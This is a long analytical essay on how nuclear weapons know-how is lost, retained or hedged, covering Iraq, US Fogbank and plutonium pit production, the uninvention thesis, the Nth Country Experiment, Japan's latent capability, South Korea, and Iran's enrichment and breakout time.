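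The US State Department announced a similar scheme for Iraqi weapons scientists in late 2003. By then Sa'id was dead, reportedly killed at a roadblock in April. NTI's *The Man with Iraq’s Bomb in his Garden* reports that Obeidi later moved to the United States with his family. Looters had stripped many of the workshops where the other scientists might have used their skills.

Iraq's experience illustrates a trade-off in such schemes. Work close to a scientist's old field is the easiest to arrange and probably the most attractive, but it keeps the skills in use, as the chemistry at Ibn Sina did. Unrelated work would let those skills fade sooner, but many of Iraq's former weapons staff disliked the industrial jobs they had been given and turned to university teaching for extra pay and more interesting work.

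## The United States: weapons know-how that was lost

Iraq's nuclear skills faded while sanctions wore out its laboratories and its best engineers moved into management. The United States had neither problem, but after the Cold War it also lost the ability to make some weapon parts, even though it kept thousands of warheads, three design laboratories and four production plants and spent billions of dollars maintaining them.

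### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The plants that made it in the 1980s closed in the 1990s. The government later dismantled them, except for a pilot plant that could make small test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how to make it, and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left.

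The agency saw the danger from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise on the pilot plant meanwhile, and look for a substitute that would be easier to make. But the new plant was the first manufacturing facility built at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with the agency about which safety rules applied. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. By then the agency had moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It had also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again and partly because the Navy preferred a material with a proven test record.

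In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all the laboratories and plants, but the problems weren't solved in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million was spent on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby and its technicians in practice.

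Even the 2008 date may be too early. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), which relays a Los Angeles Times article, reports that the Navy had apparently not received any refurbished warheads by late May 2009.

GAO treats the episode mainly as a failure of management. The plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's delay, so better planning might have kept the programme on schedule and hidden the loss of know-how. But the agency needed two years of practice only because it had forgotten how to make the material. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

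The loss was also recoverable. The $69 million, which did not include building the new plant, was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later reported that an impurity had mattered in the original Fogbank process and that nobody had noticed it at the time. A retired technician could have remembered every step and still not mentioned it. The people of the 1980s got the right result without knowing one of the reasons for it, so strictly this was not tacit knowledge. Better records and a longer handover would have helped with much of the process, but probably not with the impurity.

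### Plutonium pits

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the pits for American warheads until 1989. By then, safety and environmental problems were disrupting much of the weapons industry, and money was moving from production to cleanup. Ritchie writes that the plant's closure left the government little choice but to end production of the W88, another submarine warhead. Officials estimated that re-establishing the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

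Los Alamos delivered its first replacement plutonium pit for the arsenal in 2007, made about thirty over the next few years, and then stopped again. In October 2024 the NNSA announced the first finished pit for a new warhead, the W87-1. Federal law requires the agency to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030, and the agency has told Congress that it will miss that date.

Lost skill explains only part of this. Los Alamos has worked with plutonium since the Second World War, so the country always had people who understood the metal. But it lacked a factory, and a new one has to meet rules that the old one did not. Safety violations likewise shut down uranium processing at Y-12 for several years, starting in 1994. Suppliers also go out of business, and regulators ban materials that the original makers used freely. A government that wants to make an old product again may therefore need a new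 way to make it, even if it still has the drawings.

The United States could tolerate these delays partly because it had old parts to reuse. When the NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb, it tried and failed to make an alternative to one critical material. GAO found that the agency finished on time only because it could take the original material from retired bombs, the military relaxed some of its requirements, and the government cut the number of bombs it wanted. A country that had destroyed its arsenal would have no retired bombs to take material from.

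### The uninvention thesis

Long before the trouble with Fogbank, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this sort of forgetting could go much further. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge as well as on documents.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and it decays if nobody uses it.
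3. If design and production stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill will die without successors.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapons after that could not simply copy them from the surviving papers and would have to go through something like the original invention again.

Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented, in a sense they call important though qualified. The dispute is about how much tacit knowledge the work needs, since few people would deny that skills decay and experts die. If a good enough set of documents can replace that knowledge, the conclusion does not hold.

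MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of the weapons and interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. *Knowing Machines*, a book by MacKenzie that includes a version of the article, describes how badly the wartime physicists underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to lead Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory allowed for a few dozen people. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because tasks that had looked like routine engineering turned out to be hard.

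The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had far better tools, including computer programs of up to a million lines that simulate an explosion, but they insisted that someone still had to judge when to trust the results. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), which draws on the same research, reports that a new designer typically needed five years to become useful and ten to count as fully experienced. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and shrinking.

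Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in claiming that judgement comes only from testing. But MacKenzie points out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to overstate what their programs could do. A harder problem is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to someone who would settle for a crude bomb.

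### How long the copies took

By MacKenzie's approximate dates, no later programme built a bomb faster than the original one did. If documents were enough, a country that had them should have been much faster.

| Country | Start of development | First device | Years | Head start from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
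| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, but little help with the weapon |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 | Reports of French help |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Possibly some Soviet help |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Reports of Israeli help |

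The Soviet Union came closest to testing whether documents alone are enough to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the American design, and the Soviet team decided that copying it would be safer than using its own. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The espionage spared them from exploring as many alternatives as the Americans had, but they still had to learn how to make the bomb.

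More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Although they had to leave the written records behind, they helped to compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked in principle, but none had seen every part of the work, and they knew little about how to make some of the components. The first plans, in 1944, assumed that the whole atomic research establishment would need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000. The British eventually changed the design they had meant to copy.

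According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan still took several years to master it. One of the officials said that having a "cookbook design" doesn't mean you can make the cake on the first try.

These dates allow only rough comparisons, as MacKenzie concedes. Each country also had to produce its own fissile material, which took most of the money and people, and nobody knows how long the weapon itself would have taken if the material had already been available. France and South Africa were in less of a hurry than the wartime United States. A poor country will also be slower than a rich one at almost anything, regardless of tacit knowledge.

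Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in California in 1952, is the one case where fissile material wasn't a problem, because it could draw on the national stock. Its cleared staff could also read whatever Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the laboratories were too sour for much face-to-face help. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and it didn't have a success until March 1955. Part of the failure came from ambition, since Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test. Newcomers needed a lot of time and people but not a teacher, and MacKenzie admits that the foreign successes count against a strong version of the thesis.

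### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Pentagon set up a secret experiment at Livermore to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear bomb. According to the Nautilus article *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory picked three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources.

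They began in the university library. Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear energy, had made public much of what they needed. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and an intermediary took it to experienced bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the answer. The three never learned who the designers were. In 1967, after three years of part-time work, they handed in a design. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

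This is a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three people without training or teachers produced a credible design in less time than a Livermore recruit supposedly needed to become useful. They were designing a much simpler weapon, but a simple weapon would be enough for a country starting again.

The experiment produced only a design on paper, so the verdict rested on the judgement of people who had built other devices. The testing arrangement also removed much of the difficulty, because the three physicists could get a reliable answer from some of the most experienced designers in the world by sending a note. A real newcomer would have to carry out its own experiments, with its own equipment and mistakes, as the Soviet and British teams did for much of their time.

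Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material rather than scientific know-how. That is probably right for a state that wants a first crude bomb, but it leaves out practical manufacturing skills, which are also needed to produce the fissile material. The uninvention thesis is therefore more convincing for making weapons than for designing them. Fogbank is consistent with this, because the United States had never lost the design of the W76.

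### Reinvention with a head start

One of the three physicists thought their big advantage over the inventors was that "we knew it could work". MacKenzie concedes that this knowledge helps. Watching someone ride a bicycle doesn't teach you to ride, but it does tell you that your early falls don't prove it's impossible. The Soviet Union moved from a modest research effort to an all-out programme after the Americans showed at Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible. Britain's test in 1952 helped to persuade the French that a country of their size could build one, and China's in 1964 showed that a poorer state could too.

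Later programmes also knew which routes to a bomb were viable. The Americans had pursued two fissile materials at once because they could not tell which would work. The Soviets knew that both had, so they could safely concentrate on one. This knowledge would survive even if the laboratories lost their expertise, since it is in histories of the Second World War.

A civil nuclear industry keeps some of the skills in use outside weapons laboratories, as in South Africa, and conventional arms makers and mining companies know a good deal about explosives. A disarmed state could also buy computers, software and machine tools that the first bomb-makers lacked or had to build themselves, though MacKenzie argues that Iraq's purchases did not make up for its lack of skilled people.

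Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, went further and argued in the 1970s that anyone who got hold of fissile material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. Other experts disagreed, and Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis that stressed the need for experienced people in several fields. Nobody is known to have tried to make such a bomb, so MacKenzie leaves the possibility open.

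Even so, "uninvention" is too strong a word, and MacKenzie's own comparison with friction fits better. Lost skill would slow a state trying to rebuild its weapons, and if it also had to produce fissile material from scratch, other countries might well notice before it finished. No former nuclear power has tried to rebuild a lapsed arsenal, so nobody knows how long that would take.

### How a weapons complex comes apart

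American weapons designers had learned their trade by taking part in nuclear tests. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, describes a cycle in which physicists, engineers and machinists turned an idea into a device and exploded it under the Nevada desert. A cycle could take up to five years, but several always overlapped, so newcomers could learn by working beside people who had done it many times. In June 1992 the government cancelled all its orders for new weapons, and that autumn Congress stopped the tests. The laboratory still had to certify every year that the old warheads would work, but it could no longer use tests to train the people who would certify them.

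During an earlier voluntary halt in testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, some senior staff left and those who remained came to rely more on their computer models. A retired designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people "start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true". When testing resumed, the results showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

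Ritchie treats the 1990s as a partial rehearsal for disarmament, although nobody in government had chosen it. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main argument for a huge arsenal. Senior officials lost interest, and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers because they no longer led to promotion. The Pentagon cut back and then abolished the post of chief adviser on nuclear weapons. The laboratories struggled to fill senior jobs, while the plants closed or fell into disrepair. These problems made each other worse, since there was little reason to train for jobs without backing or repair plants without orders. Critics at the time accused the Clinton administration of "erosion by design".

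Congress responded with a series of commissions on how to keep the expertise. The government also paid for the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which replaced nuclear tests with simulation, laboratory experiments and expensive new research machines. Ritchie draws on Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, who call this work "sociotechnical repair". They mean that the laboratories had to rebuild equipment, reorganise how they produced knowledge and find a new account of their purpose, just to keep existing warheads more or less as they were. Their point also qualifies the uninvention thesis, because institutions with enough funding can find other ways to renew knowledge after an activity stops.

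The ability to test weapons proved harder to restore. In 1993 President Clinton required the Department of Energy to be able to carry out an underground test within two to three years of an order. The Nevada site held exercises and kept a list of retired staff who could come back. In a 2021 study, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed long ago, and most of the equipment had fallen out of use. John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

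Ritchie concludes that governments should be wary of plans, such as Jonathan Schell's, to keep a disarmed state ready to rearm quickly. People would have to spend their careers practising for something their government had renounced, and somebody would have to defend the cost every year. The United States struggled to stay ready just to resume nuclear testing, even while it still had the weapons.

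## Japan: keeping the ability to build a bomb without building one

Japan has been able to make the material for nuclear weapons since the 1970s but has never built a bomb. Civil nuclear power has justified most of the cost, whereas American officials had to find money every year to maintain weapons skills they hoped never to use. People still disagree about whether Japan planned this ability as a quick route to a bomb or acquired it as a side effect of its energy policy.

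### Hedging and latency

The usual definition of nuclear hedging comes from a 2002 article by Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, on countries that had turned back from the bomb. He defined it as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. A state can become latent as a side effect of civil nuclear power, but hedging is always deliberate.

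John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, applies a stricter standard for hedging than Levite does. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2022), he expects a hedging state to be doing at least some work on the weapon itself and to be developing or buying missiles that could carry it. A government that merely valued its civil plants as insurance might therefore count as hedging by Levite's standard but only as latent by Carlson's.

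Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence agencies and scholars have repeatedly seen a desire for the bomb where there was little or none, because they did not seriously consider other motives. American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's machine tools in 2002.

### What Japan has

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. British and French plants had extracted the plutonium held overseas from Japanese reactor fuel. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025, but the share held at home grew because 1.3 tonnes returned from France as fresh fuel.

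The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. By that measure, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 weapons, but nearly all of it is mixed with uranium. A weapons programme would have to separate the two, which Carlson says isn't difficult. Only about two thirds of the plutonium consists of the isotopes that fission most readily, whereas weapons states have traditionally used a much purer grade. The lower grade would still work, but it would make a first design harder.

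Japan also has a small centrifuge plant. Carlson put Japan's enrichment capacity in 2022 at 75,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year, about two thirds of what one ordinary power reactor needs. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, so the plant could make material for about fifteen bombs a year if its operators rearranged the centrifuges.

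The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is far larger. It could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, but it has never opened commercially. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that its owner has postponed completion 27 times. The government still promises completion by the end of March 2027, but the local governor says the plant "will definitely be delayed" again. Even on the official schedule, reprocessing would not begin until the second half of the following fiscal year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). An older plant at Tokai stopped work in 2006, and Rokkasho's trials with spent fuel ended in 2008. Many of the people who eventually run the plant will probably never have reprocessed fuel there, so this skill may be fading as well.

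Japan has no nuclear missiles, but its Epsilon space rocket, which first flew in 2013, burns solid fuel, as most modern long-range missiles do. It could lift far more than the 500 kilograms that export controls use as a warning threshold. A warhead would also need a re-entry vehicle and accurate guidance. Even experienced rocket engineers can fail, as when motors for an improved Epsilon exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

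### The studies of around 1970

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and within a few years Japanese officials were quietly studying whether to build one too. Academics working for the cabinet's research office concluded, in a two-part report from 1968 and 1970, that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs without great difficulty but would gain little from them. Japan's people and industry were crowded into a few cities that a larger nuclear power could destroy, and a Japanese bomb would alarm the country's neighbours and isolate it diplomatically.

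The best evidence of hedging is a 1969 planning paper by Foreign Ministry staff. It recommended that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being, but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and prevent others from interfering with this. That is close to the definition of hedging that Levite published over thirty years later. But the paper was an internal discussion document, and nobody has shown that the cabinet adopted it or that it determined which plants Japan built.

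Meanwhile, Japan was making formal commitments not to build a bomb. Its Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded, as it regularly does, that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. Japanese governments have long held that the constitution would allow a minimal nuclear force for self-defence, so the formal barriers are a statute, a treaty and a policy, all of which a determined government with a majority could abandon.

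Japan's three non-nuclear principles are now under some pressure. In August 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said her government "firmly maintains" them (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*). In October, however, she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about how new security documents would word them, according to a Japanese newspaper report relayed by the Chinese state agency Xinhua (*Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles*, 2026). She has long favoured changing the third principle to let American nuclear weapons into Japan. That change would not permit Japan to build its own.

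### How long a Japanese bomb would take

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from almost no time to five years. Joe Biden, then the American vice-president, said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". Commentators often suggest six months to a year. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun described an internal government document that estimated a prototype warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who was in charge of defence in 1970, wrote in his memoirs that a study he ordered that year estimated it would take five years and 200 billion yen. The study also found that Japan had nowhere to test a bomb.

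The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Japan's breakout time, like South Africa's, is close to zero because it already has the fissile material. A crude device would take longer, and a warhead that a missile could carry would take longer still. Carlson gives no figure for Japan, but he warns that a state that had prepared in advance could turn diverted plutonium into weapons before other countries could intervene. Nobody has found such preparations in Japan, which makes the official estimates more believable than Biden's remark. Officials also had the best access to Japanese industry, though those who opposed a bomb had some reason to make it look slow and expensive.

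Deciding to build a bomb might also take a long time. In 2011 the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that so many ministries, companies and local governments can block changes to Japan's nuclear policy that no prime minister could easily turn the civil programme into a military one. A secret project would need help from engineers at electricity companies, and IAEA inspectors visit their workplaces.

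### Hedge or side effect

Japanese politicians have sometimes described the civil programme as a hedge. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that Japan should keep its reactors because they would let it make a warhead quickly, which he called a tacit deterrent. Carlson cites similar remarks by Satoshi Morimoto, made before he became defence minister in 2012.

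Carlson would look for several other signs:

- plants for enrichment or reprocessing that make no economic or technical sense;
- work on explosives, electronics or other weapon parts;
- missiles suited to nuclear warheads;
- a serious military threat to the country.

He thinks the plants may be the only sign outsiders can see, because a state can hide weapons research and much of the equipment has ordinary uses.

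The economic case for Rokkasho is weak. Japan planned the plant to supply fast breeder reactors, which would have produced more plutonium than they consumed, but has ended its breeder programme. Reprocessing for ordinary reactors costs far more than buying uranium, and Japan already has more plutonium than it can use. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) restated the country's principle of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose and its 2018 policy of reducing the stock, but the stock did not fall in 2025.

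Domestic politics could also explain why Japan has carried on with the plant at Rokkasho. The surrounding prefecture agreed to store spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If the project collapsed, the prefecture could send the fuel back to power stations that have little room for it, and some of those stations might have to shut down. A government could therefore want to finish an uneconomic plant for reasons unrelated to weapons.

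Carlson's other signs are mixed. Japan has nuclear-armed neighbours and capable rockets, but there is no public evidence that it has worked on a weapon. A government that wanted the option ready would hardly have let its main plutonium plant fall decades behind schedule, and it would have worked on the warhead, which would probably take the most time. Most likely, Japan built its plants for energy, some officials valued the military option that came with them, and this became one more reason to keep them. That is hedging by Levite's definition, at least for those officials, but not by Carlson's.

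### South Korea's request

South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. It began a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure, and France dropped a plan to sell it a reprocessing plant. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and separated a similarly small amount of plutonium. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, it may enrich or reprocess only if both governments agree.

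South Korea has pressed for US permission to enrich and reprocess throughout 2025 and 2026. In November 2025, after President Lee Jae-myung met Donald Trump, the two governments announced that the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The announcement did not itself give the consent that the 2015 agreement between the two countries requires.

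South Korea has a better commercial case for enrichment than Japan has for Rokkasho. It runs more than twenty reactors and buys a large share of its enriched uranium from Russia. Western buyers have begun to turn away from Russian suppliers since Carlson wrote that the world had too much enrichment capacity to justify new national plants. But South Korea already has powerful ballistic missiles, and Carlson cites polls in which at least 60 per cent of South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons. An enrichment plant there would worry outsiders more than one in Japan, even if it were entirely civil.

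### What latency does for a state

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach also used their data on latent states to test whether latency affects conflict. They found that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants were less likely to be threatened or attacked militarily. In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann combined statistics with case studies and found that latency helps to deter attack and increases a state's influence, but can also provoke arms races and conflict. He argued that latency works best for states that do not seem to be racing for a bomb.

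Whitlark and Mehta's own research, by contrast, suggests that the deterrent benefits of latency "may be overstated". They cite Vipin Narang's finding that even having nuclear weapons does not deter much unless a state has a suitable plan for using them. They do find a diplomatic benefit. In a statistical study with Eleonora Mattiacci, they found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes were in the open. One of their examples is Japan, which received substantial American military and economic help after 1972.

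Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used the prospect of a bomb to bargain with stronger states. Such a threat works only if the other side believes that the state could build a weapon and that it will refrain if it gets what it wants. Few will believe the threat if the state has hardly any nuclear technology, and a state on the verge of a weapon cannot credibly promise to stop. Volpe concluded that a state is in the best bargaining position around the point at which it is becoming able to produce fissile material, so further capability can reduce its influence.

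Cause and effect are hard to establish in any of this work. Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic strength lead states to acquire latency, and each of these also affects how often a state is attacked and how much help it receives. Japan had an American security guarantee before it had a reprocessing plant. If China or North Korea has held back from attacking it, the American arsenal is the obvious reason, and statistics covering about thirty latent states cannot easily separate the effect of latency from that of American protection. Volpe's cases show more clearly how the bargaining worked, but he chose countries that had bargained, so the cases are less useful for judging how often latency gets a state nothing.

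Ford suggested in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a weapon was part of the reason Biden opposed an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites. Six months later Israel and the United States bombed them. Whitlark and Mehta had argued in 2019 that other states might copy Iran because, unlike Iraq and Syria, it had reached latency without its nuclear plants being bombed. Ford also hoped that Japan's plutonium and new long-range missiles might make China's leader, Xi Jinping, more cautious, but offered no evidence that they had.

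### Deterrence without weapons

If the ability to build a bomb deters at all, it might still do so after every country had dismantled its arsenal. Ford traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for an international authority to run the world's nuclear plants. The authority could not have stopped a country from seizing the plants on its soil, so the planners wanted similar plants in other countries. A country that seized its plants would then know that others could do the same.

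Jonathan Schell developed this into a scheme for abolition in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. States would destroy their nuclear weapons by treaty, limit their conventional forces and keep defences against a few hidden missiles. They would also stay ready to rebuild their nuclear weapons, so a state that cheated would have a lead of only a few weeks. Schell wrote that as states dismantled more of their weapons industries, "blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

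Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, objected in a 2009 essay that this would be a nervous world. A dozen countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to destroy one another's weapons facilities before anyone else finished. The first country to build a few bombs could dictate terms, so each side in a serious quarrel would have reason to start rebuilding early. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. A country with missiles hidden in submarines has much less reason to hurry, because it can still retaliate after an attack.

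Schell answered that such a race would at least begin from nothing. Today a mistake could lead to the use of thousands of warheads within an hour. In a disarmed world, governments would have weeks to negotiate, and the first weapons would be few. Governments could also bury or scatter their workshops to make a first strike less tempting, but that would make cheating harder for inspectors to detect.

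Ford doubts that a world of mutual latency would be stable, even though he thinks rebuilding would be "vastly easier" than building the first time. The trouble with Fogbank suggests that rebuilding modern warheads would be harder than he thinks. If recovering lost skills takes years and might fail, the knowledge left in a disarmed country would do little to deter a neighbour that could win a war in a month.

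But slow rebuilding would also make Schelling's race less dangerous, because nobody could win it in a few weeks and inspectors would have more time to notice a country rebuilding. The greatest danger would come from some countries being able to rearm faster than others. A country with Japan's plutonium could probably rearm long before one that had closed all its nuclear plants, and both would know it. Carlson proposes putting enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control, as Germany, Britain and the Netherlands do with their enrichment company Urenco. The partners oversee the plants together and the operators do not have access to the centrifuge designs, so a government that seized a plant could not easily copy it. This would remove part of the head start that a civil industry gives, but not the plutonium a country already has.

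## Iran: enrichment know-how after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Japan has run nuclear fuel plants for decades without an attack. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment plants in a 2015 agreement, dropped those limits after the United States withdrew, and then lost the plants to Israeli and American bombing. By December 2026 Iran had no enrichment plant that outsiders knew to be working. But it probably still had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons, and most of the engineers who had produced it were presumably alive.

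### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

Iran started its centrifuge programme in the 1980s with designs and parts from A. Q. Khan's network. It later set up the Amad Plan, a secret project to design a nuclear warhead, under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted this work in the autumn of 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and some related activities until 2009. It thought Iran had only done scientific studies and acquired some of the skills needed. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb.

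After the halt, Fakhrizadeh kept many of his staff together in a series of new defence research organisations, where they could go on working in related fields. The records survived too. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about half a tonne of paper and disks, including plans for five warheads. Iran called the archive a fabrication, though IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at another Tehran site that Israel had pointed out.

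South Africa said it had destroyed its drawings, whereas Iran kept its own in safes. Keeping them looks more like hedging than habit, since a government that wanted to make the halt permanent would have had good reason to burn them. Habit may still have played a part, because government departments rarely throw away expensive research. Iran lost little when Israel stole the files, because its staff still knew what was in them.

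### The 2015 deal and the one-year breakout time

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States and five other powers. American negotiators designed it around breakout time, and some proposals to halt AI now use the same measure. They estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months and wanted to lengthen it to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond.

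Breakout time depends on how fast the centrifuges can enrich uranium and how much of the work the operators have already done. Enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. Each does a little under one SWU a year, so together they could do about 4,500 a year.

Iran was also allowed to hold 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That stock contained only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, but starting from it would have saved roughly 900 SWU. The remaining 4,100 SWU would have taken the permitted centrifuges about eleven months, and the operators would have needed more time to rearrange the cascades.

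Limiting the centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because Iran had about ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium before the deal. Starting from that stockpile, it would have needed only about 1,500 SWU for a weapon, which even the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have supplied in four months.

To meet the limits, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and poured concrete into the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor, a possible source of plutonium. It put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage but did not have to destroy them. Inspectors monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. The IAEA (2025) estimated that checking Iran's commitments under the deal and using its wider inspection rights there cost €10.4 million a year.

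The deal did little to reduce what Iran's engineers knew. They kept their jobs and could test small numbers of more advanced centrifuges within agreed limits. Those limits were temporary, and President Obama conceded in 2015 that after about thirteen years, as Iran brought in better machines, breakout time would shrink almost to zero.

### Faster enrichment after the American exit

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them in stages. It exceeded the caps on its stock and enrichment level in July 2019, and enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. It also installed thousands of advanced centrifuges, which have several times the enrichment capacity of the IR-1.

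| | Before the deal, 2015 | Under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 5 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg of hexafluoride | About 9.9 tonnes |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000, nearly all IR-1 | 5,060 IR-1 enriching | IR-1 and thousands of advanced machines |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About a year | Less than two weeks |

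During these years, Iran's engineers gained knowledge that the deal would have delayed, including how to run advanced centrifuges in large cascades and how to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. When diplomats tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, American officials reportedly expected that restoring the old limits would give a breakout time of well under a year. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and dismantled the new centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to build and run them.

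In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the workshops where it makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, notes that access had still not resumed, so the agency could give no information about how many centrifuges Iran had. Some of them may never have been in any of the bombed plants.

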